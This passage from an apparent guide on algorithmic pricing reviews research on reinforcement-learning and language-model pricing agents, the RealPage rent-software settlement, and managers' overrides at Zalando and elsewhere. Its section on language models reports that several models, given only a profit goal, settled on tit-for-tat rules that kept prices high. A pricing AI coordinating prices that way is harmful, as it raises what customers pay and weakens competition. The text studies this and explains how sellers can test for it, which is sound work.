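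In the example, separate prices bring the shop 25 per cent more profit than one price, but losing a fifth of all customers to anger over the prices would cancel that gain. Real gains are much smaller. Instacart claimed that its pricing software could raise a grocer's sales by 1 to 3 per cent. Even at 3 per cent, losing about 3 per cent of sales to annoyed customers would cancel the gain.

Keeping price tests secret delays the reaction but probably makes it worse. Instacart had assured retailers on its website that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment", a line Groundwork Collaborative quoted in its report. By the time the tests ended, the FTC had also demanded details of the pricing software (Vimal, 2025, *FTC launches inquiry into Instacart’s AI-led pricing tool*).

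## Checking what happens when rivals also use pricing software

In most of the examples so far, only customers reacted to the shop's prices. Rivals react too, and many now use software to do so. Two pricing agents can both end up charging prices above the competitive level, even though each maximises only its own company's profit and the companies have never communicated. Economists call this tacit collusion, unlike explicit collusion, in which companies agree on their prices.

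### Why high prices can last without an agreement

Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price every day. Each earns $100 a day if both choose the low price and $150 a day if both choose the high price. A seller who undercuts a high-priced rival earns $200 that day, but the rival charges the low price from the next day on, and both then earn $100 a day.

On any single day, undercutting pays. Over an unlimited future with a discount factor of γ per day, staying high is at least as good if

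150/(1 − γ) ≥ 200 + 100γ/(1 − γ)

which works out at γ ≥ 0.5. The undercutter gains $50 once and then loses $50 on every later day, so undercutting pays only for a seller who cares little about the future.

The rival can deter undercutting by retaliating with low prices for only two days, if γ is at least 0.62. One day is not enough, because losing $50 tomorrow never outweighs gaining $50 today.

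The rival's response time also matters. If the rival takes n days to respond, the undercutter earns $200 on each of those days, and the condition for high prices to last becomes γⁿ ≥ 0.5. High prices can therefore last if the rival responds within 13 days with AIGP's daily discount factor of 0.95, or within 68 days with the Tmall agents' 0.99. A manager who checks rivals' prices once a month is too slow in the first case, but software that checks daily is fast enough in both. A long horizon helps an agent value returning customers, but it also makes high prices easier to sustain.

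Two agents might never arrive at high prices, because charging the low price every day is just as stable. Researchers have therefore used simulations to find out which outcome learning agents reach.

### What simulated agents learned

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had pairs of Q-learning agents set prices against each other. Each agent chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Its state held only the two prices from the previous period, and its discount factor was 0.95. The agents started with random prices and explored less over time. The team ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and normally ended a session once neither agent's policy had changed for 100,000 periods.

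They measured the result as a profit gain:

(profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 per cent when the sellers compete fully and 100 per cent when they price like a monopolist. For two sellers it was between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on how fast the agents learned and how much they explored. In the game above, a gain of 85 per cent would mean earning $142.50 a day instead of $100.

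| Simulated market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, demand varies at random | 70–80% |
| Two sellers, one with a quarter of the other's unit cost | 71% |
| Two sellers, discount factor 0.35 | 16% |

High profits alone don't prove collusion, because agents that learned badly could also charge too much. Calvano's team therefore forced one trained agent to cut its price for a single period. The other agent cut its price in the next period, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In sessions where both agents had settled at a price of 1.78, the second agent cut by about 13 per cent, whatever the size of the forced cut. The forced cut lowered the first agent's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

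*Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, a later paper by the same researchers (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues), studies a market where retaliation is harder because agents can't be sure whether a low price comes from a rival or from weak demand. The agents still learned to collude, given enough time. Price wars broke out after undercutting and also after chance drops in demand, then faded. So the price wars that pricing executives expect from software would not prove that the sellers are competing.

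### Too slow, or just a mistake?

With mid-range settings, Calvano and colleagues' agents needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle. That is over 2,300 years at one price change a day, or about 19 months at one a minute. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argued in 2022 that this makes such collusion unlikely in practice. Calvano's team accept that the time scale is an open issue but note that prices start to rise much earlier.

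The usual reply to the objection about training time is that a company wouldn't train an agent from scratch on real customers. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, point out that developers can train it against other software in a simulator and then launch the finished policy. This addresses the objection, but the agent then faces rivals that were trained differently. It is most likely to face rivals similar to its training partner when competitors buy their software from the same supplier, which does happen.

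The other objection is that the high prices come from poor exploration. An agent that rarely tries undercutting may never discover that it is profitable. *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* (Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria, 2025) reviews two findings that support this objection. Asker and colleagues (2022) got high prices from agents in markets where retaliation could not work. Epivent and Lambin (2024) repeated the 2020 simulation and found that agents retaliate against a rival's price increases as well as its price cuts, which makes no sense as a way to deter undercutting.

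Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues' *Algorithmic Collusion* replies that Asker's agents explored mechanically, and that agents that explore at random do learn real collusion. This doesn't address Epivent and Lambin's result. The 2020 simulations are better evidence of real collusion, because agents with a low discount factor or no memory of past prices earned only modest gains. If poor exploration were the whole explanation, those agents should have charged high prices too. Retaliation probably explains most of the effect in that study, though some apparent strategy may be a by-product of how the agents learned.

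The cause of a high price matters to the company that runs the agent, because better training would lower the price if it is an error caused by poor learning, but not if it is a side effect supported by retaliation.

The common design, a forecast with an optimiser, can reach high prices through a simpler mistake. Suppose the example shop has a rival with the same $10 unit cost. When the shop charges p and the rival charges q, the shop sells

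100 − 4p + 2q

units a day, and the rival's demand has the same form. If each shop chooses its best response to the other, both charge $23.33 and make $711. But suppose their prices have always moved together, because both follow the same supplier's costs. Software that ignores the rival then estimates demand as 100 − 2p and charges $30, and both shops make $800. Either could make $900 by cutting its price to $25 alone, but neither shop's records include a day when only one price changed.

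Neither shop retaliates here, and neither agent needs to be told that the other exists. A randomised price test at one shop would show how many customers it could win from its rival, and would probably lead both shops to lower their prices.

### Petrol, online shops and rents

German petrol stations provide the most telling real-market comparison. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied places with two competing stations. According to Normann and colleagues' summary, margins were significantly higher where both stations used pricing algorithms, but where only one did, margins were about the same as under human pricing. This pattern is consistent with weaker competition, because if the software had simply forecast demand better, a station using it alone should have gained too. However, the stations chose whether to adopt the software, so places where both did may have differed in other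 ways.

Musolff (2026) observed a cycling strategy among online sellers, in which a pricing program undercuts its rival step by step, then jumps back to a high price once it can't go any lower. Suppose two such programs take turns undercutting each other by $1, from $10 down to the competitive price of $2, before jumping back to $10. Customers pay the lower of the two prices, which averages about $5.10. Yet seven of every nine moves are price cuts, so a manager who counted cuts would think competition was fierce.

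The main study of rental housing is Calder-Wang and Kim's *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), which examines whether pricing software leads to efficiency gains or price coordination. The two are hard to tell apart in a boom, because software that detects rising demand early will raise rents even without coordination. They are easier to distinguish in a slump, when efficient software should cut rents quickly and coordinated software should keep them from falling.

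Normann and colleagues cite all three studies as evidence that pricing algorithms can raise prices or mark-ups, or help sellers coordinate. The studies are much weaker evidence about reinforcement learning. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) note in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* that simple if-then rules remain far more common than learning agents in online retail.

### The RealPage case

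RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that helps landlords set rents. Press reports about it led renters to file a class action in October 2022, and more than 40 similar complaints followed, according to an April 2026 legal briefing on Mondaq. The federal government and several states then sued RealPage in North Carolina. They alleged that its software used confidential data from competing landlords to set rents, and that it limited rent cuts and aligned prices between users. They also alleged that RealPage held meetings where competitors shared sensitive information.

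On 24 November 2025 the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement. It required RealPage to:

- stop using competitors' confidential data when the software works out rents;
- train its models only on confidential data at least 12 months old, and never on active leases;
- stop using models that estimate the effect of location more finely than by state;
- remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned prices between users;
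- stop running market surveys that collect sensitive information;
- keep pricing strategies, and market trends based on confidential data, out of its meetings on the software;
- accept a monitor appointed by the court;
- cooperate in the government's case against landlords that used the software.

The monitor's term is three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing case* (2025). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that the deal includes no financial penalty or finding of wrongdoing. Dixon (2026) reported on 19 May, in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, that a federal judge had approved the deal.

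North Carolina's case continued after the approval, WSOC-TV reported in *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. The state's attorney general alleges that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas. According to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*, a group of states has asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal leaves the states with nothing to sue over.

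Landlords have settled too. Greystar, one of the largest in the country, paid several states $7 million. In the renters' lawsuit, a Tennessee judge gave final approval in October 2026 to settlements worth about $360 million with dozens of landlords (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). A settlement isn't a verdict, so neither that sum nor the federal deal establishes how far the software raised rents.

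One disputed feature was a "governor". According to Hillenbrand and colleagues, the government alleged that when the revenue-maximising rent rose, the software used it at once, but when it fell, the software used an average that included earlier, higher figures. For example, if the revenue-maximising rent went from $2,000 to $2,100 and back, the software might lower the rent only to $2,050. The settlement requires the feature to treat rises and falls alike and to let users set it themselves.

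### Shared data and independent learning

The simulated agents saw only each other's past prices, which any seller can collect from a public website, whereas RealPage's software allegedly pooled confidential data from competitors. A landlord could have followed its recommendations without retaliating against anybody and still have charged more than one who set rents independently.

The settlement sets different limits on the data the software uses to recommend a rent and the data used to train it, as the law firm Fenwick explains in *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*. Neither set of limits would affect two agents that learned from their own sales and from published prices.

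American courts have so far made a similar distinction. Mondaq's briefing reports that cases have tended to go ahead when plaintiffs alleged that software combined competitors' confidential data. An appeals court rejected a claim about Las Vegas casino hotels, where the software's recommendations weren't binding and didn't rely on rivals' confidential information. Federal agencies have argued for a broader rule, under which a court could infer a conspiracy when competitors subscribe to the same algorithm. The section on the law covers statutes that add further rules on shared pricing software.

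### When people can refuse the software's advice

Most simulations leave out the manager who decides whether to use the agent. Normann and colleagues studied that decision in a laboratory experiment with 300 people. Pairs of sellers chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and 60 computerised customers bought from the cheaper seller if its price was 4 or less. After each round there was a 95 per cent chance of another, which works like a discount factor of 0.95. Everyone played five of these repeated games.

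A third of the participants set prices themselves. Another third could hand all their decisions to an algorithm at the start of each game. The last third could ask for its recommendations and override them. The algorithm, produced by reinforcement learning, charged 4, the monopoly price, as long as both sellers did. After an undercut, it charged 1 until both sellers had charged 1, and then went back to 4.

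| Average market price | First game | Fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Full delegation available | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Recommendations available | 2.09 | 2.22 |

By the fifth game, prices were lowest where people could get recommendations and highest where they had no algorithm. When both sellers delegated fully, the price was always 4, but after the first game both did so in only about a quarter of markets. In a third of the markets where only one seller delegated, the other repeatedly undercut the algorithm by charging 3, then charged 1 to reset it. This strategy earns 105 a round on average, less than the 120 from charging 4. But it leaves the seller who delegated with only 15, so these participants apparently gave up money to beat their opponent. Many of the sellers who were undercut this way then stopped delegating.

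Recommendations failed for a different reason, as participants often did not follow them. About 82 per cent asked for recommendations, but when the algorithm recommended a price of 1, between 32 and 43 per cent charged more. The algorithm kept recommending 1 until both sellers complied, so sellers who charged more to escape the price war prolonged it.

Hillenbrand and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, found that human control can also raise prices. Their 966 participants wrote rules on a dashboard modelled on the tools Amazon sellers use. Each rule set an opening price between 2 and 10 and a response to making or losing a sale. The rules then ran for 50 periods, during which participants could not intervene. Each pair played five games and could change their rules between games.

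The team varied only the information and shortcuts on the dashboard. Every participant could build every possible rule. Afterwards, the team matched each participant's first rule with the rules of people who used the plain dashboard.

| Dashboard | Average price | Against users of the plain dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.43 | 3.23 |
| Neutral chatbot | 3.52 | 3.18 |
| Warning about price wars | 4.13 | 3.56 |
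| Warning and a chatbot that encouraged cooperation | 4.15 | 3.59 |
| Warning and three ready-made rules | 4.26 | 3.53 |
| Warning and one-click tit-for-tat | 5.28 | 3.86 |

Tit-for-tat matches the rival's last price. The final version of the dashboard also included an explanation that both sellers would earn more if they used this rule and opened at 10. Forty per cent of the rules people wrote with that version were of the tit-for-tat type, compared with 8 per cent on the plain dashboard. When the rival used the plain dashboard, the one-click version raised prices by 0.63, compared with 1.85 when both sellers used the one-click version. About a third of its effect therefore remained when the rival had never seen the advice, and the rest came largely from both sellers using the same dashboard.

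The two results are compatible because people had different kinds of control. In the first experiment, they could refuse the algorithm or override it during a price war, and they often did so even though it lost them money. In the second, they fully controlled the rules, but the software's supplier influenced their choices. Neither group consisted of professional sellers. A pricing manager who answers to shareholders is probably less willing to lose money out of spite, so the first result may not apply to companies as well as the second. The next section covers other ways managers' overrides can raise or lower a company's profit.

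### Language models as price setters

Hillenbrand and colleagues then gave the plain dashboard to three openly available large language models, Meta's Llama 3.3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5, with instructions to maximise their own average profit. They ran the last two both with and without a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers.

Llama produced lower prices than people did, while the more advanced models produced higher ones. GLM-5 in reasoning mode had the highest prices of any model or human group in the study. Although nobody had told the models to cooperate, most of them settled on rules like tit-for-tat with high opening prices, and the reasoning versions did so most consistently.

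The team also paired different models with each other. The average price across 75 mixed and matched pairs was 3.55, not significantly different from what people reached on the plain dashboard. When both models used reasoning, the average was 5.20, about as high as with the one-click advice, but this comes from only 15 pairs. The models may also have recognised a textbook problem, since tit-for-tat is a famous answer to this kind of game. A real market with hundreds of products and changing costs would be harder to recognise.

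Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, and Giebel, Rösner and Schröder (2026) also found that competing language models set prices above competitive levels. There is little evidence from live markets. Alibaba's AIGP already uses a language model to choose discounts, but its reported tests cover sales and returns on investment, not how rivals respond. Repricing companies such as Seller Snap and Feedvisor offer fully autonomous modes, and Amazon's assistant for sellers can change prices with the seller's approval. The simulations suggest that prices could rise without anyone planning it if competing sellers give similar models the same simple instruction.

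### Checks that one seller can run

A seller can test its own pricing software even though it can't inspect a rival's. It can start by comparing its margin over cost in each market before and after a rival starts using pricing software. Rivals rarely announce this, but a sudden increase in how often they change prices is a good clue. If margins rise only where the rival has also switched, and costs and demand haven't changed, the pattern is the same as at the German petrol stations.

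A seller that has estimated how its rival's price affects its own sales can also work out where its price lies between the competitive and monopoly prices. In the two-shop example these are $23.33 and $30, so a price of $28 is 70 per cent of the way from the first to the second. The shops' profit gain at $28 is 91 per cent, because profit changes little near its peak. Price is therefore a clearer warning sign than profit in the upper part of the range.

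Next, the team can test how the agent responds to a rival's price cut, as Calvano and colleagues did. The team runs a copy of the agent without showing its prices to customers, lowers the rival's price for one day and then restores it. In the two-shop example, the best response to a rival's price of q is 17.5 + q/4 dollars, so a rival's cut of $4 justifies a cut of only $1. If the agent cuts by $5 and stays low for a week after the rival's price has recovered, it has probably learned to retaliate. The team should repeat the test with a price rise. If the agent cuts its price then too, it is more likely to have learned a response that makes no commercial sense than to have learned to retaliate.

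The third check is to retrain the agent against other opponents, such as a seller with a fixed price, a seller that always undercuts, and an agent built with a different method. The team then swaps the opponents, as Hillenbrand and colleagues did with their participants' rules. If prices are high only between agents that trained together, the main danger is that a rival will buy the same pricing software from the same supplier.

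For each opponent, the team should also calculate the most profitable response and compare its profit with the agent's. A large gap points to an error that better training can fix. A high price with almost no gap is more worrying, because the agent has little to gain by changing its behaviour. Calvano and colleagues' agents usually fell short of the maximum profit by less than half a per cent.

If the agent does retaliate, the team can remove rivals' past prices from its state so that it can't see the price cuts it would retaliate against. The demand model must still account for rivals, or the seller may make the same mistake as the two shops that charged $30. Lowering the discount factor would also weaken retaliation, but the agent would then undervalue repeat customers.

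A company that buys its software should ask the supplier whether the product pools confidential data and which opening prices or rules it suggests to competing clients. It can test for a hidden governor, a rule that limits price cuts more than price rises, by feeding the software equal rises and falls in demand and comparing the price changes. In all these tests, the company should build the simulated rival from published prices, because asking the real rival how its software works would risk turning independent pricing into an agreement.

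## What managers should watch and when they should override

Checks before launch can't cover everything that happens once an agent sets live prices, so someone has to keep watching it. An ordinary sales dashboard is a poor tool for this because sales figures change for many reasons besides the agent. Suppose the example shop puts an agent in charge of its coupons in the autumn. By the new year, the share of customers who buy again within three months has risen from 78 to 81 per cent, and the manager credits the agent. But the shop has kept some randomly chosen customers on the old coupons, and their share has risen from 78 to 83 per cent because of Christmas, so the agent has done two points worse than the old coupons.

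The customers who still get the old coupons are a holdout group, and the two-point difference between the groups is a causal indicator. Both groups went through the same Christmas, so only the agent's coupons or chance can explain the difference.

*Your AI is already setting prices* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026), by two investors and a pricing adviser, describes a fashion platform whose pricing software raised margins by 8 per cent in 21 days. Conversion and basket size also rose, and returns fell. Three months later, sales were down 40 per cent. Candelon and his co-authors blame the software, but they don't name the company or report a comparison group, so the fall may have been seasonal. A holdout group would have shown which explanation was right.

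### Six indicators

The times in this table are rough, and the slower ones depend on how often customers buy.

| Indicator | Harm it can show | When it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold per customer | Lost volume | Days to weeks |
| Share of customers who buy again | Damaged relationships | One or more buying cycles, often months |
| Share of sales made at a discount | Customers who wait for offers | One to three months |
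| Complaints per 1,000 customers | Prices that seem unfair | Hours to days |
| Gap between the prices offered to different groups | Unfair differences | At once |
| Margin over cost, compared with markets where rivals price independently | Weaker competition | Weeks to months |

The team should divide volume and repeat purchases by the number of people in the group at the start, because a per-visitor figure can hide lost customers.

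The share of sales made at a discount is harder to interpret because it rises when the agent sends more coupons, even if customers haven't learned to expect them. The team can get a clearer reading by occasionally giving the agent's customers and the holdout group the same offer for a week. If the agent's customers respond less, the earlier discounts have probably changed what they expect to pay, as seems to have happened on Taobao Live.

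Complaints come early, but some customers leave without complaining. Complaints can also rise in both groups if an unfair price makes the news, so the team should watch the total as well as the difference between the groups.

The team can record every price the agent offers, so it can see price gaps without waiting for sales. It can use the holdout group to tell whether the agent created a gap or it already existed under the old pricing, though customers may object in either case.

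A holdout group inside one market can't show whether the agent has weakened competition. If rivals respond to the agent by raising their prices, the holdout products benefit too, so the difference between the two groups stays near zero. The team has to compare whole markets instead.

### How large the holdout group must be

Suppose 80 per cent of customers normally buy again within three months, and the shop wants to know whether the agent's coupons have lowered that to 78.5 per cent. By the usual standards, a test should have a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when there is none (5 per cent significance) and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80 per cent power). With two equal groups, the number of customers needed in each is

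n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.785 × 0.215) / (0.8 − 0.785)² ≈ 11,500

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the significance level and the power. The next bracket measures how much the two groups vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many customers.

Companies don't need to keep half their customers off the agent's coupons, and few want to. If the agent's group is very large, nearly all of the uncertainty in the comparison between the groups comes from the holdout group.

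| Fall in retention from 80% | Customers in each of two equal groups | Customers in a 5% holdout group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2,900 | 1,500 |
| 1.5 points | 11,500 | 5,900 |
| 0.5 points | 101,000 | 53,000 |

A company with 118,000 customers could therefore detect the 1.5-point fall with a holdout group of 5,900. If the agent raises profit per customer by 4 per cent, the holdout group costs the company 0.2 per cent of its profit. A company with 20,000 customers couldn't reliably detect that fall even if it held out half of them, so it would have to wait for a larger effect or combine data from several periods.

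These numbers apply to coupons. For list prices, the holdout group usually has to be made up of products or places, so the shop needs to count those instead of customers.

A permanent holdout group can show slow damage that a short test misses, but it needs some upkeep. The shop should randomly assign some new customers to it as they join, or the group will end up mostly made up of long-standing customers. The shop should also update the old pricing rule as costs change, because comparing the agent with prices left unchanged for two years would make the agent look better than it is.

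Some people in the holdout group may also pay more than their neighbours for years. Replacing a tenth of the group each year limits that and still leaves most members with a long record.

### Alarms and repeated looks

Managers can spot some problems without statistical analysis. If a price goes outside its bounds, or a product that normally sells 40 units a day sells none, something is almost certainly wrong.

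Retention alarms are harder to set because the difference between the groups moves by chance. Suppose that every week for a year, a team checks all the data collected so far and sounds an alarm if the difference exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. If the agent has no effect, the chance of at least one false alarm during the year is about a third. With 12 monthly checks, it is about a fifth. Raising the threshold to about 2.6 standard errors lowers the chance over those 12 checks to 5 per cent.

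The stricter threshold also misses more real harm. With 5,900 customers in the holdout group, the standard error is about 0.54 points, so the usual threshold is a fall of about 1 point and the stricter one about 1.4. If the true fall is 1.5 points, the measured fall will exceed the stricter threshold in only 58 per cent of readings, compared with 80 per cent for the usual one. A reasonable compromise is to investigate when the measured fall reaches 1 point and pause the agent when it reaches 1.4.

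Watching six indicators makes a false alarm more likely, so the team should decide in advance which one or two can stop the agent without further discussion.

A real fall in retention isn't always a reason to stop the agent. In the company with 118,000 customers, a 1.5-point fall means about 1,680 fewer returning customers each quarter. If each would have brought in $50 of later profit, the company loses $84,000. Whether that loss is too large depends on how much the agent adds to quarterly profit, measured against the same holdout group.

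### Who may stop the agent

Stopping an agent by mistake is usually cheap. Suppose the example shop's agent earns 2 per cent more than the fallback price. A day without the agent then costs about $16, while a day at $55, a price at which nobody buys, costs $800, as much as about 50 unnecessary one-day stops. It therefore makes sense to let anyone on duty switch to the fallback price, and to let only the person responsible for the agent restart it.

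The company needs to name that person and give them the authority to act. Mark Billige, the pricing consultant, told Spann and colleagues that whether a price comes from a person or a system, "someone has to own the pricing decision". Spann and colleagues suggest that a corporate oversight committee could do the ongoing monitoring. A committee can review results and set thresholds, but it meets too rarely to catch a faulty price quickly.

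Some decisions need approval before the agent acts. Candelon and colleagues would ask whether the company can quickly reverse a decision, whether it is routine, whether explicit rules cover it, and whether the company could repair an error without a public crisis. If any answer is no, they would not fully delegate the decision. By this test, an agent could mark down slow-moving shirts without approval but would need it to raise the price of generators during a flood. The test is their opinion, and they offer no evidence that companies using it do better.

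Drawing on company examples, Bertini and Koenigsberg also advise companies to set guardrails, choose a suitable use for the software, explain its benefits to customers, put one person in charge, and override the software when necessary.

*Dynamic Pricing Can Optimize Profits but Alienate Customers*, an article from the University of Texas's McCombs School of Business, draws similar advice from Spann and colleagues' survey and interviews. It advises companies to find out whether their customers accept changing prices, make the software easier for staff to understand, and keep people involved even when decisions are automatic.

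Spann and colleagues recruited 83 survey respondents through a platform for pricing professionals and their own LinkedIn accounts, and 71 gave usable answers. Most worked for large, long-established companies that made less than a quarter of their sales online. Those reluctant to use pricing algorithms worried about opaque software, loss of control and whether customers would consider the prices fair. Managers who didn't use the algorithms tended to overestimate the benefits, so underestimating them doesn't explain the reluctance.

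These opinions come from a small, self-selected group, and they show what managers worry about rather than whether their overrides help. In the gift-shop case that Spann and colleagues describe, managers turned their concerns into limits on overnight price changes, price differences between similar products and the number of price changes per week. Such limits at least apply the same way every day, whereas an override depends on one person's judgement of one price.

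### Zalando's overrides

The best evidence on that judgement comes from two randomised experiments at Zalando, reported in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024). Three of the four researchers worked for the company.

Each week, Zalando's forecasting model predicts demand for each product in each country at 15 discount levels. An optimiser, not a reinforcement-learning agent, then picks a discount between 0 and 70 per cent to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Its guardrails include limits on the discount and the weekly price change, partly because the forecasts are less reliable at unusual prices. *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans* (Gouttes, 2024) reports that the system covers about 900,000 articles in 25 countries and that its goal is profit over the whole year.

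Category managers, each responsible for part of the range, can override the software's prices, but only to lower them, and they set the same discount in every country. Pricing managers then approve the changes for their country in batches that can contain thousands of products, checking the overall level of discounts rather than each price. During the study period, overrides accounted for about 7 per cent of daily prices, 15 per cent of revenue and 7 per cent of profit.

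A category manager may notice a fashion trend before it shows in the data, or see that a product is overstocked. But she can't tailor thousands of prices to each country. Some managers interviewed at the company also distrusted the software because they couldn't see how it worked.

To limit the risk, the first experiment covered only the overrides that looked worst. The team used Zalando's forecasts to compare the expected profit margin at each manager's price with the margin at the software's price, then ranked the overrides by the difference and kept the bottom half. This left 32,897 products in 12 countries. The team grouped these products into clusters to keep close substitutes together, and for 15 days blocked the overrides in a random half of the clusters. The category managers didn't know about the experiment.

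The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and lasted 13 days. This time the team blocked every override in the treated clusters, whatever its rank. The table shows the effects on articles with overrides (an article is one product in one country).

| Effect of blocking | First experiment, worst half | Second experiment, all | Second experiment, worse half | Second experiment, better half |
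|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | +36% | +15% | +15% | +15% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% | −27% | −50% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% | −21% | −51% |
| Profit | +237% | −13%, not significant | +10%, not significant | −32% |

Huelden and colleagues give the price rises in the first two columns as 30 and 14 per cent, but those are differences in logarithms. The actual rises are about 36 and 15 per cent.

The profit gain of 237 per cent is large partly because the overridden articles were earning or losing so little. The team divided the change in profit by the size of the profit or loss they would have expected with the overrides in place. A gain of 237 per cent could therefore mean that a €100 loss became a €137 profit, or that a €100 profit became €337. When they split these articles by rank, one half was making a loss under the overrides and the other a small profit, so a small difference in the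 starting figure could have changed the percentage a lot.

In the second experiment, the estimated effect of blocking all overrides ranges from a 29 per cent loss of profit to a 4 per cent gain. Blocking probably cost Zalando money, although the result isn't statistically significant. In a simpler analysis that ignores profits from before the experiment, the estimated loss is 30 per cent and just reaches significance. That analysis is less reliable because the articles with blocked overrides were already earning less before the experiment, though that gap could be due to chance.

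The ranking separated better overrides from worse ones. Blocking the better half reduced profit by 11 to 54 per cent, so those overrides were clearly worth keeping. The evidence against the worse half is less consistent. Blocking overrides that met the same criteria raised profit enormously in the first experiment, but in the second the gain was small and could have been chance. A company that copies Zalando's method should expect the ranking to be useful but shouldn't count on gains as large as those in the first experiment.

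Across the whole range, blocking overrides had little effect. Units sold fell by 5.5 per cent, and the changes in revenue and profit weren't significant. Other prices in the treated group fell slightly. Huelden and colleagues attribute this to the software balancing the overall price level. If they are right, the software partly made up for the missing discounts by lowering other prices.

They also suggest that the better overrides work because guardrails keep the software from making large price cuts, while a manager who knows the product can safely make larger ones. They did not test this. If it is true, repeated profitable overrides beyond the same limit are a sign that the limit is too tight.

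### What two weeks of profit leaves out

Zalando randomised articles rather than customers, so a shopper could see articles from both groups on the same visit. Even a much longer version of the experiment couldn't show whether blocking overrides made customers less likely to return, because no group of customers saw only one kind of price. Measuring that would require a customer holdout group, which would mean charging different customers different prices, and Zalando does not do that.

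In the first experiment, the blocked articles sold 65 per cent fewer units. Some of the missing buyers may have bought something else from Zalando, and others may have gone to a rival and stayed there. But fewer discounts may have kept reference prices high, which would help later sales. We can't tell from the experiments which effect was larger.

Profit over two weeks also leaves out what happens to unsold stock. Suppose a shop has 100 jackets that it bought for $45 each. A manager wants to charge $50, and the software would charge $68. At $50, the shop sells all 100 jackets in two weeks and makes $500. At $68, it sells 35 and makes $805, with 65 jackets left. If it later sells those for $50, its total profit rises to $1,130, and the software's price was better. If it has to sell them at $35, its total profit falls to $155, and the manager was right. The higher price earns more overall only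 if the remaining jackets sell for more than about $40.

Zalando's optimiser takes stock into account, and the company wants profit over the year, but the experiments measured it over 13 and 15 days. This could make blocking overrides look better than it was, especially when the overrides were meant to clear stock. A stronger test would follow each article until its stock is gone.

### Managers who act too rarely or too inconsistently

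At Zalando the software sets the price unless a person steps in. When the software only gives advice, managers may be slow to act on it. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine hotels with about 50 rooms each, using about 14 months of records for each hotel. The software changed its recommended price for a given room and date about once every seven days, but managers changed the actual price only once every 35 days.

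When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation about 84 per cent of the time, or 95 per cent if the recommendation had moved by more than 10 per cent. Accepting the recommendation took one click, while setting another price required opening a separate screen. Prices that managers set themselves moved only about 0.7 per cent for each 1 per cent change in the recommendation.

Garcia and colleagues couldn't inspect the software, but they estimate from their model that the advice was exaggerated by about a fifth. They think the supplier recommends larger changes than it believes are right because it wants managers to act sooner.

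According to the model, the managers' price changes recovered only 1 to 3 per cent of the profit the hotels would have lost by never changing prices. Leaving prices entirely to the software would recover 4 to 36 per cent of it, mostly because the software would change prices more often. These gains were estimated with a model, not measured in an experiment, and they don't account for whether guests came back.

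In the same model, managers have most of the useful information about the best price. They rarely use it because setting prices takes time they would rather spend running the hotel. An arrangement like Zalando's would suit them, since prices would keep changing and managers could step in only when they had information the software lacked. Garcia and colleagues mention another option, offered by some suppliers, in which the software changes prices on its own within a set range and needs approval to go outside it.

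Prices in sales to other businesses often depend on a conversation, so people might seem most necessary there. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, worked with an American metals seller whose 17 salespeople priced each order themselves. For each salesperson, they built a model that copied her past pricing. The model used no information she didn't have, but it applied her rules the same way every time.

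The experiment lasted eight working days and covered 2,075 quotes. Salespeople first entered their own prices. For a random 60 per cent of quotes, they then received an email with the model's prices and could accept them, edit them or keep their own. For the rest, the email showed only the prices they had entered, so that a second look at the quote couldn't explain any difference between the two groups.

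Average profit per product line was $105.11 with the model's advice and $94.16 without it, a gain of about 11 per cent. More clients accepted the quotes, while profit on accepted quotes barely changed. But salespeople moved towards the model's prices on only about 19 per cent of quotes. If the whole gain came from those quotes, profit on them would have risen by about $56 a line, or 60 per cent. That seems too large for such a modest intervention, so the true effect is probably smaller than 11 per cent.

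Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer then simulated other arrangements. Using the model for every quote raised expected profit by 4.9 per cent over the salespeople's own prices, and letting software choose between the model and the salesperson for each quote raised it by 7.8 per cent. The software left complex orders to salespeople. Columbia Business School's summary recommends automation for common orders from repeat customers, and people for complex orders and new customers. This division is plausible, but nobody had tried it on real clients when the simulations were done.

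| | Zalando | Nine hotels | Metals seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who normally sets the price | Software | Manager | Salesperson |
| Main human weakness | One discount for every country | Rare price changes | Inconsistent prices |
| Where people seem to help | Overrides that the forecast ranks highly | Local knowledge | Complex orders |
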